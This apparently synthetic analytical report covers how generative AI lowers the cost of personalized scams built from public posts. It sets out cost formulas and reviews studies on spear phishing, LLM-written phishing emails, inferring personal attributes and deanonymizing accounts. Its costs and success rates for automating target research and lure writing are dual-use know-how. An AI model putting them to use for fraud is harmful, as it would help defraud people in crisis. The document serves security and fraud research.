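# Generative AI and the cost of personalized scams built from public posts

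## What a personalized scam is and how its cost is counted

A personalized scam is a fraud attempt tailored to one person using facts about them. The facts often come from what the person or an employer has put online, such as a job title, a conference photograph or a post about an illness. This kind of fraud is far older than the internet, but it was scarce because somebody had to find the facts and write a new letter for each target. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or speech on request, now does some of that work for pennies. How much this changes fraud depends on how large a share of the whole job the automated work was.

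### From a public post to a payment

In an invented example, Dana, a warehouse planner, writes on a professional networking site that her employer has closed the warehouse and that she is looking for work after eleven years. Two days later, a recruiter sends her a message that mentions her old employer and the eleven years, and describes a planning job twenty minutes from her home. Dana fills in the linked application form. Over the next week, the recruiter answers her questions about hours and holidays, then asks her to pay for a background check. Both the job and the recruiter are fake. The vacancy is the pretext, the invented story that gives the recipient a reason to believe the message. Because the story exploits a private emergency, this is also a crisis-exploiting scam, a term that also covers frauds built on public disasters.

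The scammer had seven jobs: choose Dana from everyone who posted that week, research her, write the message, send it, answer her replies, take her payment, and move the money where her bank could not recover it. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, groups these into three tasks (pick a target, get access to something, turn the access into money) and argues that the last is much harder than it looks. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024), in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, list five phases instead: collecting targets, collecting information about them, creating emails, sending them, and checking and improving the results. They think a language model, an AI system trained on text that can read, summarize and write, can automate all five. But their list leaves out the week of answering Dana's questions and the payment, and a fair amount of the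 disagreement about AI and fraud is about whether to count those steps.

The case for automating the early steps is strong. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, built a tool in which a language model searched the web for each person, usually read two to five sources such as social media and workplace pages, and compiled a short profile. A model then wrote an email from the profile. Their models date from 2024, so current systems can do at least this much. The work doesn't have to be reliable either. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, point out that if a model's mistakes spoil one attack in ten, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value. A fake recruiter who gets Dana's employer wrong will get no reply and can move on to someone else.

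Bulk-mail software automated the sending of messages long before language models existed. Sending still costs money because spam filters block domains that have sent too much mail, so the offender has to keep buying new ones.

People still do most of the work in the later steps, though perhaps not for long. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, in which workers in guarded compounds build an emotional bond with a victim by text and then steer the victim into a fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did only first contact and trust-building chat. The other 13% handled the extraction of money, along with laundering, management and technology. The compounds already used language models, and Gressel and colleagues judge the chat work well suited to automation.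 But once a victim trusted the operator, junior staff had to pass the case to a senior one. Headcount is a poor guide to spending here, because many of the junior workers, unlike the senior staff, were trafficking victims.

Moving the money is the step that generative AI seems least able to take over. Most bank transfers are reversible, so thieves have relied on money mules, people who accept a transfer and send the money on in a form the bank cannot cancel. A mule lasts for one or two transactions. Herley concluded that password thieves were limited by how many mules they could recruit, not by how many passwords they could steal. Since then, scammers have partly avoided this obstacle by getting victims to buy and send cryptocurrency themselves, but somebody still has to launder the proceeds.

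### Generic and tailored messages

Dana's message is an example of phishing. NIST, the US standards agency, has a glossary entry, *phishing*, that collects definitions from several government documents, all of which involve tricking someone into disclosing information. Because a fraud victim may simply pay, this report defines phishing slightly more widely, as a deceptive message meant to make the recipient click a link, give up information or pay. Generic phishing sends every recipient the same message, while spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient. A personalized scam often begins with spear phishing but can also begin with a phone call, and it includes everything that happens after the first contact.

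Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath describe the choice between generic phishing and spear phishing before language models as "cheap and ineffective or expensive and effective". Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the total cost. Generic phishing is scalable, but spear phishing is not, because researching two thousand people takes twice as long as researching one thousand. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that an attacker who spends effort on each person reaches far fewer people, and so has to choose targets whose value is well above average and visible from outside, such as a company's finance director rather than Dana.

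*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives a more everyday example. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. This argument held as long as a person had to do the research. Carlini and colleagues think language models may free attackers from having to choose between tailored attacks on a few people and generic attacks on many, and they seem to be right about the research step.

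### The two formulas

Five quantities are enough to describe the economics:

- *c* is the cost of contacting one target. It takes in choosing, researching, writing and sending, plus that target's share of set-up costs such as building the software.
- *p* is the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link.
- *h* is the cost of following up one click: answering questions, keeping the story going, taking the payment, moving the money.
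- *q* is the conversion rate, the share of people who click and then lose money.
- *m* is the average amount the offender takes from each person who loses money.

Researchers report click rates per message sent or per message delivered. The rate per message delivered is always at least as high, because filters stop some mail. An offender pays for every message sent, so *p* in the formulas has to be the rate per message sent. *h* is an average over everyone who clicks, from the person who gets suspicious after two lines to the person whose scam takes three weeks and requires paying a money mule, so it tends to rise when *q* does. In scams with no link, a reply counts as a click.

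Suppose an offender contacts *N* people. The contacts cost *N·c*. Of those people *N·p* click, and following them up costs *N·p·h*. The number who lose money is *N·p·q*. Dividing the spending by the number of victims, *N* cancels:

$$\text{cost per victim} = \frac{c + p\,h}{p\,q}$$

The other formula gives the expected takings from one person contacted, less the cost of contacting and following up that person:

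$$\text{profit per target} = p\,q\,m - c - p\,h$$

Heiding and colleagues use the same takings term, *p·q·m*, in their economic model. They count the time and money that go into each email as costs but leave out the time needed to turn a click into revenue, which they note probably makes their profit estimates too high. The *h* term includes that time. Herley also insists, more generally, that costs include finding victims and turning access into cash, and that the gain be averaged over all attempts, including failures.

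### Why cheaper messages may change little

The cost per victim is *c/(p·q) + h/q*. The first term is what the offender spends on messages for each victim, and the second is what the offender spends on conversation and payment. If *c* falls to zero, the second term does not change.

How much work an offender saves by automating the messages depends on how the work was split between producing them and following up with people who click. An offender who spends half an hour researching and writing each message, and gets a click from one person in ten, spends five hours per click. If the follow-up takes an hour, fully automating the messages removes five sixths of the work. If it takes thirty hours, as a long romance fraud easily might, automating them removes one seventh.

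Each click brings in *q·m* on average and costs the offender *h*. If *h* is larger, the offender loses money on the average click, and cheaper messages can't make the scam profitable. If *q·m* is larger, a lower *c* makes it worth contacting people like Dana, who are less likely to click or have less to lose.

A more convincing message can even reduce the offender's profit. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why the senders of a notorious type of scam email kept using a story that most people recognized at once. In one online collection of such emails, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the promised money. His answer was that an absurd story drives away doubters before the scammer spends time on them. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but each person who replies takes hours of the scammer's time, which is wasted if they back out. If one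 respondent in a hundred will eventually pay, the net gain from that one has to be 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation just to break even. Herley argued that a more plausible story would bring in more replies and probably more victims, but earn less. In the terms above, it raises *p*, but the extra respondents are likely to drop out, so *q* falls and *h/q* rises.

Herley supports this model of a rational offender with the wording of the emails, not with anyone's accounts. The model also assumes that conversation is expensive. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) reversed his argument in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They argued that if the labour of persuading people to send money limits scams, a language model matters most because it can hold the conversation, with hundreds or thousands of people at a time. An offender with nearly free conversations has no reason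 to repel doubters. This forecast, made months after ChatGPT appeared, concerned *h* far more than *c*. Most measurements since then have been of *c* and *p*.

### What can measure each quantity

Experiments measure *p* by sending people harmless imitations of phishing messages and recording who clicks. In the best design, the groups differ only in the message they received, so that a difference in clicks can be attributed to the message. These experiments cannot take anyone's money (in Heiding and colleagues' study, the link opened a questionnaire), so they leave *q* and *m* unmeasured. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of *q* in the literature, so they borrowed conversion rates from ordinary marketing and warned that illegitimate businesses may differ. Volunteers who have signed up to receive emails from a university project may also be more likely to click than strangers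 would be.

Researchers measure *c* by logging the fee for the model and, for comparison, timing themselves doing the same work by hand. The fees are so small that the exact figure hardly matters, but they don't all cover the same work. The fraction of a cent reported in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) covers only writing an email, while the roughly four cents in Heiding and colleagues' study includes research on the recipient. These figures show what the work costs a competent team with a working tool, but not whether offenders have such a tool or use it.

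Surveys and crime records count victims instead. Complaint data include only frauds that victims reported to an authority, which leaves out people who were too embarrassed to report or saw no point. A victimization survey asks a sample of the population whether they were defrauded, so it also reaches people who never reported it. The best-known American one, the *National Crime Victimization Survey*, covers about 100,000 people in 49,000 households, and one of its stated purposes is to estimate unreported crime, according to ICPSR's guide. However, the US Office for Victims of Crime (2017) warned that both the police figures and the national survey had gaps for internet fraud in particular.

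Even an exact count of victims would not show why the number changed. The number is *N·p·q*, so it can rise because offenders contact more people, because more of those people click, or because more of the clicks end in a loss. The count also would not show whether AI was involved. If an interviewer reaches Dana next year, she can report that a fake recruiter took her money, but she cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote to her. Estimates of money lost are even less reliable. Herley concluded that the widely quoted estimates of cybercrime losses rested on bad statistics and were wrong by orders of magnitude.

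## Setting the baseline: what tailoring cost and gained before language models

Before language models, most fraud went out in bulk because bulk messaging was so cheap. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich and colleagues took over about 1.5% of the output of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent junk email in 2008, and tracked one pharmacy campaign from sending to attempted purchase. Of 347.6 million emails, mail servers accepted about 83 million. The emails produced 10,522 visits to the shop, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or roughly one attempted purchase for every 12 million emails sent. A sender can profit at that rate only if another million messages cost next to nothing.

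Estimates for tailored messages from those years are rougher. John Seymour, a data scientist at the security company ZeroFOX, told MIT Technology Review (2016) that spear phishing took "tens of minutes per target". Computerworld put writing a single email at five to ten minutes, presumably without the research. Both figures are remarks in news stories, and researchers did not time the work properly until later. At half an hour per target, one person could target 16 people in an eight-hour day.

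Bulk sending was still the norm a decade after Storm. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, 2020) measured more than 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails sent to Gmail users. The campaigns were short and at first glance indiscriminate, but a person's location, demographics and email habits affected the odds of being targeted.

### What a friend's name was worth

The best-known measure of the gain from tailoring is a success rate of 72% with it, against 16% without. It comes from an April 2005 experiment at Indiana University, which Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues described in *Social Phishing* (2005; journal version 2007). They wrote a program that crawled social network sites for publicly listed friendships and built a database of tens of thousands of relationships. They then matched the names against the university's address book, so that every target was a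 student there. The targets were 18 to 24 years old.

The researchers emailed 487 students under the forged name of a friend and sent another 94 the same message from an invented person with a university address. According to Schneier on Security's *Phishing Studies*, the message consisted of "hey, check this out!" and a link. The link led to a page on an outside domain that asked for the student's university username and password. The researchers counted a success only if the university's login system accepted the password, which they did not store.

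In the friend group, 349 of 487 students (72%) gave up a valid password, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) in the other group. Giving up a password is a stricter test than clicking a link, so these figures are not click rates.

Researchers still use the result, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* cites it as the gain from adding social-network context, but the finding is narrower. The original researchers tailored only the sender, so they measured the value of a trusted name, which a stranger posing as a recruiter doesn't have. They also forged the sender's address, and they noted that digitally signed email would have reduced their success.

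The size of the gap is uncertain too. The comparison group had only 94 people, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, and using a friend's name could have multiplied that rate by anywhere from three to eight. The comparison message came from a university address, and a fully generic message might have done worse. On the other hand, the researchers chose targets partly by how much they had disclosed about themselves online, because they wanted typical phishing victims rather than typical students.

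Two side results suggest that a high response doesn't require much knowledge of the individual. Because of a coding error, a third group of 260 students received a garbled email in which each recipient appeared to be the original author of a message addressed to somebody else, yet 53% entered their passwords. Jagatic and colleagues also cite an exercise at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grade report from a fictitious colonel. The message suited all the cadets, and nobody had researched them individually.

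The Indiana attack was also cheap. It was a class project, and the crawling needed only off-the-shelf tools and beginner's scripting. In 2005 a program could already put a friend's name on an email at almost no cost per target, but reading about a person and inventing a story to fit was still expensive.

### Competing with bulk mail

Herley used the Indiana result in 2010 to argue that tailoring usually doesn't pay. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* he compares two attackers with the same budget. Carl attacks in bulk, and Klara spends effort on each person. Klara matches Carl only if her advantage in victims per person contacted, times her advantage in money per victim, makes up for the people she can't reach. In the notation used earlier, with *N* for the number of people contacted:

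$$\frac{(pq)_{\text{Klara}}}{(pq)_{\text{Carl}}}\times\frac{m_{\text{Klara}}}{m_{\text{Carl}}}\;\ge\;\frac{N_{\text{Carl}}}{N_{\text{Klara}}}$$

We can roughly estimate the right-hand side from a campaign like Storm's, which sent 350 million emails and took in $2,800, by assuming that it broke even. If Klara spends one hour of minimum-wage work on each person, $2,800 gets her 386 people. Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many. Herley remarks that a 4.5-fold improvement from personalization does little to offset a gap that large.

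This comparison is somewhat unfair to Klara. The 4.5 is measured against students who trusted a university address, 16% of whom gave up a password, whereas Carl's pharmacy spam yielded about eight buyers per hundred million emails. Herley concedes that yields this low give Klara a chance, though he thinks it a hard one. In the Storm figures, Carl made 28 sales of about $100, so Klara matches his revenue if 28 of her 386 targets, or one in fourteen, lose $100 each. If each victim lost $1,000, she would need only three. Whether she can manage that depends on *q* and *m*, which the Indiana experiment could not measure.

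Herley's other point against Klara seems stronger. Carl's methods flood the market with stolen passwords, and because money mules are scarce, each password becomes worth less. Carl can make up for this by sending more email, but every extra target takes Klara another hour. Over time she earns less per victim for the same amount of work, which gives her a further reason to stick to wealthy, visible targets.

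The same arithmetic applies to a bulk sender considering some tailoring. Each Storm email earned $0.000008. Multiplying the yield by 4.5 would add less than three thousandths of a cent per email, so the tailoring has to cost less than that. Any human effort would cost more, and so would the language models that Heiding and colleagues used. They paid about four cents to research and write to one person, which is more than a thousand times too much. Automated tailoring would therefore lose money on selling pills at Storm's rates, but it could be profitable for a fraud that takes thousands of dollars from each victim, because a few cents per target is a small part of the expected takings.

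### The figure of 0.1% and 66%

Security writers often argue for the effectiveness of tailoring by citing the statistic that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails and causes 66% of breaches. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues repeat it in that form in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. The statistic comes from *2023 spear-phishing trends* (2023), a report by Barracuda, which sells email security.

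The first half of the claim has changed as others have repeated it. Barracuda found nearly 30 million spear-phishing emails among 50 billion emails in 3.5 million mailboxes. *Spear Phishing Trends in 2023* (Sjouwerman, 2023) quotes the company's own wording, "less than 0.1% of all emails sent", which is correct, since the share is 0.06%. But The CyberWire's *Barracuda Networks reports 2023 spear phishing trends* (2023) gives it as 0.1% of all email-based attacks, and Czybik and colleagues give it as a share of phishing emails. Barracuda put spam and malware at about 16% of emails, or 8 billion, and the spear-phishing emails come to about 0.4% of that. As a share of phishing alone, the figure would presumably be higher still.

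The 66% figure is harder to trace. Besides its email data, Barracuda used a December 2022 survey of 1,350 IT professionals by the market researcher Vanson Bourne. A mail filter doesn't detect breaches, so the 66% probably comes from the survey. The CyberWire attributes the remaining third to spam and malware. That excludes breaches through unpatched servers or stolen laptops, so "all breaches" can only mean breaches that began with an email.

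If the numbers are taken literally, one spear-phishing email is about 500 times as likely to cause a breach as one bulk email, while the Indiana students were 4.5 times as likely to fall for the tailored message. Some of the difference may be real, because attackers who tailor also choose firms worth attacking and keep trying. But some may come from IT staff remembering the targeted attack and forgetting the ordinary one. Barracuda also had a commercial interest. In its press release (2023), the chief technology officer urged businesses to invest in protection with artificial intelligence capabilities.

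The figure is decent evidence that tailored email was rare in 2022, at least among the emails that Barracuda's systems recognized, but weak evidence that such email did damage out of proportion to its volume. It doesn't show how much better tailoring works, and because it covers organizations, it has no bearing on what someone like Dana, the job seeker in the earlier example, might lose.

### Why an implausible story could save money

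Klara's problem is the cost of contacting people. Herley's 2012 argument about Nigerian scam emails concerns the cost of dealing with those who answer.

Suppose an offender can send one of two letters to the same million addresses. The absurd letter gets 100 replies, and 10 of those people eventually pay $1,000 each. The plausible letter gets 2,000 replies, and 20 people pay. The numbers are invented, and the cost of sending is small enough to ignore. The better letter depends on what it costs to handle one reply:

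| Cost of handling one reply | Profit from the absurd letter | Profit from the plausible letter |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $8,000 | −$20,000 |
| $5 | $9,500 | $10,000 |
| $0.20 | $9,980 | $19,600 |

The plausible letter brings in twice as many victims, but also 1,890 more people who talk for a while and then back out. At $20 a conversation, those people cost far more than the extra victims bring in. The two letters are equally profitable at $5.26 a conversation, because the 1,900 extra replies bring in $10,000 in total.

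Herley states the rule behind his 99-to-1 example. Let *C* be the cost of an attempt that fails, *G* the net gain from one that succeeds, and *d* the share of people in a group who would pay. Pursuing the whole group is profitable only if

$$d > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

For the extra repliers, *d* is 10 in 1,900, and the rule gives the same $5.26. As *C* approaches zero, so does the right-hand side of the rule, and any group with a few potential victims is worth pursuing.

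The security blog Flying Penguin disputed Herley's explanation of the Nigerian emails, citing the linguist Ottenheimer's finding that the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors and bankers. This counts against Herley's description of the people who answer as the most gullible. It weakens his arithmetic less, because that requires only that people who answer an absurd letter are more likely to pay than people who answer a sensible one, whatever their education.

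Cheap replies also let offenders with small budgets attempt these scams. In Herley's example, an offender with $10,000 spends $20 per attempt and finds a paying victim once in a thousand tries. The scheme may be profitable on average, but there is a 60% chance that the money runs out before the first victim. At 20 cents per attempt, the same budget covers 50,000 tries, which would yield about 50 victims at the same success rate. Schneier and Raghavan expected cheap conversation to widen the pool of victims as well, since far more people will believe a subtle and flexible scammer than one claiming to be the king of Nigeria.

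The cost of moving the money doesn't restore the old reason to scare off doubters. An offender pays a money mule only when a victim pays, so that cost just reduces the profit from victims. Offenders might still want to scare off doubters, though, because each of the 1,980 people who back out of the plausible scam can report the account or the website. If enough of them do, the offender has to keep replacing both.

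Herley suggested defending against scams by feeding offenders false leads, plausible people who will never pay. Hobbyists known as scam-baiters were already doing this by hand. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes a system that does it with a language model, and that started more than 2,600 conversations with real scammers in five months. If the scammer is also using a model, the wasted conversation takes little human effort on either side. That may be why the system is designed mainly to collect information, such as the bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets that scammers use.

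### A program that wrote the messages

The first serious attempt to automate the writing of personalized scams came in 2016. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, Seymour and Tully described SNAP_R, a program that sent tailored phishing posts on Twitter. It sorted users by how likely they seemed to respond and how valuable they looked as targets, found a topic each one often posted about, and used a neural network to write a short post on that topic with a link. It then posted at an hour when that person was usually active.

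Twitter suited SNAP_R because posts were short and people there tolerated broken English. Email was harder. An earlier program, which wrote emails to phishers to get them to click a link, got 2 responses from 41 emails. Training SNAP_R's network took five and a half days on a machine rented at 65 cents an hour, or about $86 in total.

In the pilot, SNAP_R sent posts to 90 people who had used the hashtag #cat. Seymour and Tully reported a click rate per message sent of 17% after two hours and "between 30% and 66%" after two days. The 30% counts only the 27 clicks they could trace to Twitter itself, and it is the safer figure because some of the others may have come from bots. The researchers compared these results with rates of 5–14% for bulk phishing and 45% for manual spear phishing, but the pilot had no comparison group, and those rates came from other people's studies, with other audiences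 and mostly by email.

Seymour and Tully also ran a two-hour contest between SNAP_R and a person. SNAP_R reached 819 people and got 275 clicks, while the person reached about 200 and got 49. They presented this as a win for the machine, which got more than five times as many clicks in the same time. The gap in click rates was much smaller, about 34% against 25%, even though the person was only copying and pasting messages under different hashtags. Per message, untailored posts did nearly as well as tailored ones, and uncounted bots could explain much of the difference.

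SNAP_R tailored its messages only by topic and time of day. It could detect that someone often posted about cats, but it could not have inferred from Dana's post about the closed warehouse that a recruiter's message would be welcome that week.

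## Pricing the research: from public posts to a profile and a draft

SNAP_R could detect the topic a person posted about most often. A language model can pick out more from a few weeks of someone's captions and comments, including the people they name, the places they go, their employer, recent events in their lives and their apparent mood. It then chooses one of these facts and writes a story around it. From Dana's post, it would take the closed warehouse, the eleven years and the search for work, and write about a job vacancy. Many models can also describe photographs, where a lanyard, for example, may show which conference someone attended.

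A patient person can do all of this in roughly the tens of minutes per target that Seymour estimated. A model takes seconds. Providers charge by the token, which averages about three quarters of an English word, and the rate is higher for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The price of researching somebody therefore depends on how much the model reads and how many times it runs. Published figures for seemingly the same job range from a fraction of a cent to several dollars.

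### Emails to Members of Parliament

The first estimate came from Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*. He used a short script to collect the Wikipedia page of every British MP elected in 2019, had GPT-3.5 condense each page into a biography, and then had models write emails to more than 600 of the MPs in the voice of a constituent. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. He estimated that an offender using a model from Anthropic could write 1,000 emails for $10 in under two hours. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity, and the key steps took him a few hours.

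Hazell never sent the emails, so his work estimates the cost of writing them but doesn't test whether anyone would respond. He conceded that parts of them were exaggerated or contrived. MPs are also unusually easy to research because each has an encyclopedia page that someone else has already compiled. Hazell was more interested in everyone else and, building on Herley, suggested that cheap drafts could make it worthwhile to tailor scams to more people. But for most people, the facts have to come from their own disorganized posts.

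### Two hundred Instagram accounts

Elham Pourabbas Vafa, Sayak Saha Roy and Shirin Nilizadeh tried this with ordinary accounts in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, published in May 2026. In July 2024 they used Meta's research tool CrowdTangle to retrieve 10,000 public Instagram accounts, and they picked 200 at random. They collected up to 20 posts per account from the previous year, for a total of 3,268, or about 16 per person. They took a screenshot of each post and had GPT-4o describe the picture and extract the caption.

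Five models then wrote the emails. Each request combined one of seven kinds of manipulation, such as a tempting offer, a false alarm or a romantic approach, with one of five kinds of personal context (location, relationships, interests, mood or events). The researchers give the example of a fake recruiter who follows up on a job-seeking post. They let the models write nothing if the posts contained too little to work with. The models produced 17,916 drafts, about 90 for each person.

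They also asked how many posts an offender needs. To answer this they measured how varied a person's vocabulary became as they added posts one at a time. If *p(x)* is the share of all the words so far that are the word *x*, and *n* is the number of distinct words, the measure is

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{x} p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)}{\log_2 n}$$

The measure lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when every word appears equally often. On average, it rose steeply over the first three posts and flattened after the fifth. By the tenth, each further post added less than 0.01. The researchers concluded that 10 to 15 posts are enough.

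That seems right for a general picture of someone's life, but the measure tracks words rather than the facts a scammer wants. The count of names of people, organizations, places and events did not level off, and each extra post kept adding about 0.6 new names. An average helps even less when a scammer is looking for a private emergency, because one post about a funeral or a lost job may be more useful than the fifty before it.

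### What the price per email leaves out

The researchers put the cost of an email at $0.002 to $0.004, and under one cent even in the most expensive case. Their own measurements give a higher figure for GPT-4. On average it read 553 tokens and wrote 208 for each email, and the rates they quote are $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written:

$$553 \times \frac{\$10}{10^6} + 208 \times \frac{\$30}{10^6} \approx \$0.0055 + \$0.0062 \approx \$0.012$$

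This is 1.2 cents, or three to six times the stated price. No offender would care about the difference. The scope of the calculation matters more, because it covers only one request to write one email.

An input of 553 tokens is about 400 words, including the instructions, so the drafting model can have received only a condensed version of a person's posts. GPT-4o had already described the posts, and the price per email excludes that expense. If describing one post costs a quarter as much as writing one email, describing sixteen posts costs four times as much as the email. The researchers could spread that expense over 90 drafts per person, but an offender who sends each person one message cannot.

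Someone also has to collect the posts. The researchers used an automated browser to open each one, which is easy for 3,268 pages but presumably much harder for millions. They also had no failed searches to pay for, because they started with public accounts. An offender who starts with a list of names will find nothing usable about some of them. A later field experiment at a university tested how many employees can be found online.

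Failed drafts add a little more to the cost. In a separate test of 105 requests per model, success rates ranged from 94% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemma, a small open model from Google. Paying for the failures raises the cost of a usable email by 6% to 67%. Finding the failures may cost more. The researchers had three other models judge every draft, adding three requests per email. An offender could skip the checking, since a bad message usually loses only one target.

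The system in *SpearBot* (2024) repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its drafts, and uses about 6,400 to 7,600 tokens per email, compared with 761 for GPT-4 in the Instagram study. At the same rates, its emails cost 13 to 15 cents each. This is a slight overestimate because the calculation assumes the model wrote half the tokens, when it read most of them.

A link also has to lead to a page, like the application form Dana filled in. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Bissyande (2026) had a range of AI programming assistants copy a real website from a picture. Among the models that charged by use, the most expensive cost $1.70, and none needed more than about fifteen minutes. Many of the open models never produced a working page, and the closest copies all came from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. One page can serve every target, so it adds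 almost nothing to *c* unless the offender wants a different page for each person.

The four cents that Heiding and colleagues paid is a better guide to *c* than any price for drafting alone, because it includes the research. It leaves out the cost of the page and of sending the message.

### How good the drafts were

The researchers thought it would be unethical to send the Instagram drafts to the people they were about, so they instead relied on a panel of strangers and on language models that scored the drafts.

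Models scored each email by answering eight yes-or-no questions, and no model scored emails it had written. Two people checked 150 of the emails, and their answers matched the models' 98% of the time. For comparison, the researchers also scored real phishing emails from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association that collects reports of phishing.

| Source of the emails | Emails scored | Judged personalized | Judged to have a credible sender |
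|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,634 | 92% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1,423 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3,959 | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 7B | 5,045 | 85% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4,855 | 75% | 57% |
| Real phishing emails | 3,937 | 9% | 15% |

These scores show that the models mostly followed their instructions, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would believe the result. Under the scoring rules, for example, an email has a credible sender if it includes details, such as a name or branding, meant to make the sender look credible.

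The bottom row is the bigger problem. The researchers had three models label 6,000 reported emails as spear phishing or not, defining spear phishing as targeted, personalized and manipulative. The models applied the label to 3,937 of them, or 66%. But when the researchers scored those emails, only 8.6%, or about 340, counted as personalized. Under that definition, the labels and the scores can't both be right. Most of the 3,937 were probably bulk messages impersonating a well-known organization. The 66% share is also hard to reconcile with Barracuda's figures, in which spear phishing was around 0.4% as common as spam and malware. So the table compares AI-written personalized email with what looks like mostly generic phishing. It is no surprise that the AI drafts were more personal, and the comparison doesn't show how they would do against emails written by a careful human fraudster.

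The raters were 70 American adults recruited online. Half rated three AI drafts and two ordinary emails, and the other half rated three of the real phishing emails and two ordinary ones. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the AI drafts averaged 2.75 and the phishing emails 4.44. The ordinary emails, from the archive of the collapsed energy company Enron, averaged 3.11 in the group that saw the drafts and 2.83 in the other. On average, raters found the AI drafts slightly less suspicious than genuine office mail.

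The gap between 2.75 and 4.44 is large, but the design probably widened it. Every real phishing email was in the database because somebody had recognized and reported it, so the sample leaves out phishing good enough to go unnoticed. The researchers chose the 35 drafts as representative examples from nearly 18,000. The panel saw screenshots without links or personal identifiers, which removed some of what a wary recipient would check. If genuine office mail lands in the middle of the scale, raters may find any email between strangers a bit odd out of context.

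The panel also could not notice false details, and most of the details were false. A person's posts contained eight or nine distinct names on average, while the drafts contained between 17 and 50, of which only one or two came from the posts. The model made up most of the rest or supplied them from general knowledge.

Some of these invented details don't hurt the scam. The name of Dana's recruiter is made up in any version of the fraud, and she can't easily tell. But if the email mentions a former colleague who never existed, or the wrong town, Dana will notice at once, while a rater in another state will not. The researchers' count combines both kinds of invention, so it doesn't show how many drafts contained errors their targets would have noticed. Nor does it show that one or two true facts are too few. The Indiana students responded to a friend's name alone, and whether more true details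 would persuade more people is a separate question.

### Guessing what a person has not said

Posts can also reveal things their writers never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone complaining about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection on the way to work. GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual turn.

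Staab and his co-authors collected 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, and had nine models guess up to eight attributes of each person. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. It got sex right in 98% of cases, place of birth in 93%, location in 86%, age in 78% and occupation in 72%, and was least accurate on income, at 62.5%.

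Running GPT-4 over all 520 profiles took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or just under four cents per person. Two of the researchers needed a week of full-time work to do the same by hand. They put this at 112 hours, or about $2,250 at $20 an hour, which comes to 13 minutes and $4.33 per profile. This somewhat overstates the time a scammer would need, because the researchers also rated their certainty and the difficulty of each guess. Even so, the 13-minute figure is a useful addition to the rough estimates from before language models, because it is based on a logged job. Soon after the first version of the paper, OpenAI announced a newer GPT-4 at about a third of the price.

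The accuracy figures measure agreement with the researchers' own inferences, and nobody asked the Reddit users whether those were right. At 85.5%, GPT-4 usually agreed with a careful human reader who had some advantages, such as seeing the name of each forum and using a search engine. If both took a joke about being a grandfather literally, the guess counted as correct. The score also covers only attributes that a human reader could infer, which averaged about two of the eight per profile.

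The weak result on income matters most to a scammer, because a model that could infer wealth from casual comments would give Herley's targeted attacker many more people to choose from. In 2023 the best model put people in the right one of five broad income bands less than two thirds of the time, in a test with only 40 people. That accuracy would still help an offender who is sorting thousands of strangers and can tolerate being wrong about many of them. Current models are likely to do better.

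Later work drops the fixed list of attributes. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system in which models work together to build as broad a profile as they can from a pseudonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report that the system's accuracy was 85% to 92%, then ask whether a model can identify the person behind an account.

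### Putting a name to an anonymous account

People often write under pseudonyms about debt, illness, bereavement and other crises that scammers exploit. An offender who could connect such an account to a real person would know that person's private story, employer, family and perhaps phone number.

To test this without exposing anyone, Lermen and colleagues chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers from the data. They then gave a model a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The model identified 226 of the 338 users correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct.

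Each search cost between $1 and $4. Including failed searches, that comes to about $1.50 to $6 for each of the 226 people correctly identified. The model did worse on Reddit, where it named 13 of 25 people who posted in academic forums and 9 of 36 who had asked for advice about software careers. At the same price per search, each success in the career forums would cost $4 to $16. Many of those users wrote about work in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project, so there was little to search for.

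Even these rates are probably too high for the average pseudonymous account, as the researchers point out. Someone who links a forum profile to LinkedIn was never trying to stay anonymous and may have given away more in every post. The test closest to real conditions used interview transcripts from 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The model appeared to identify nine of them, but the researchers had to judge the matches themselves and couldn't be sure.

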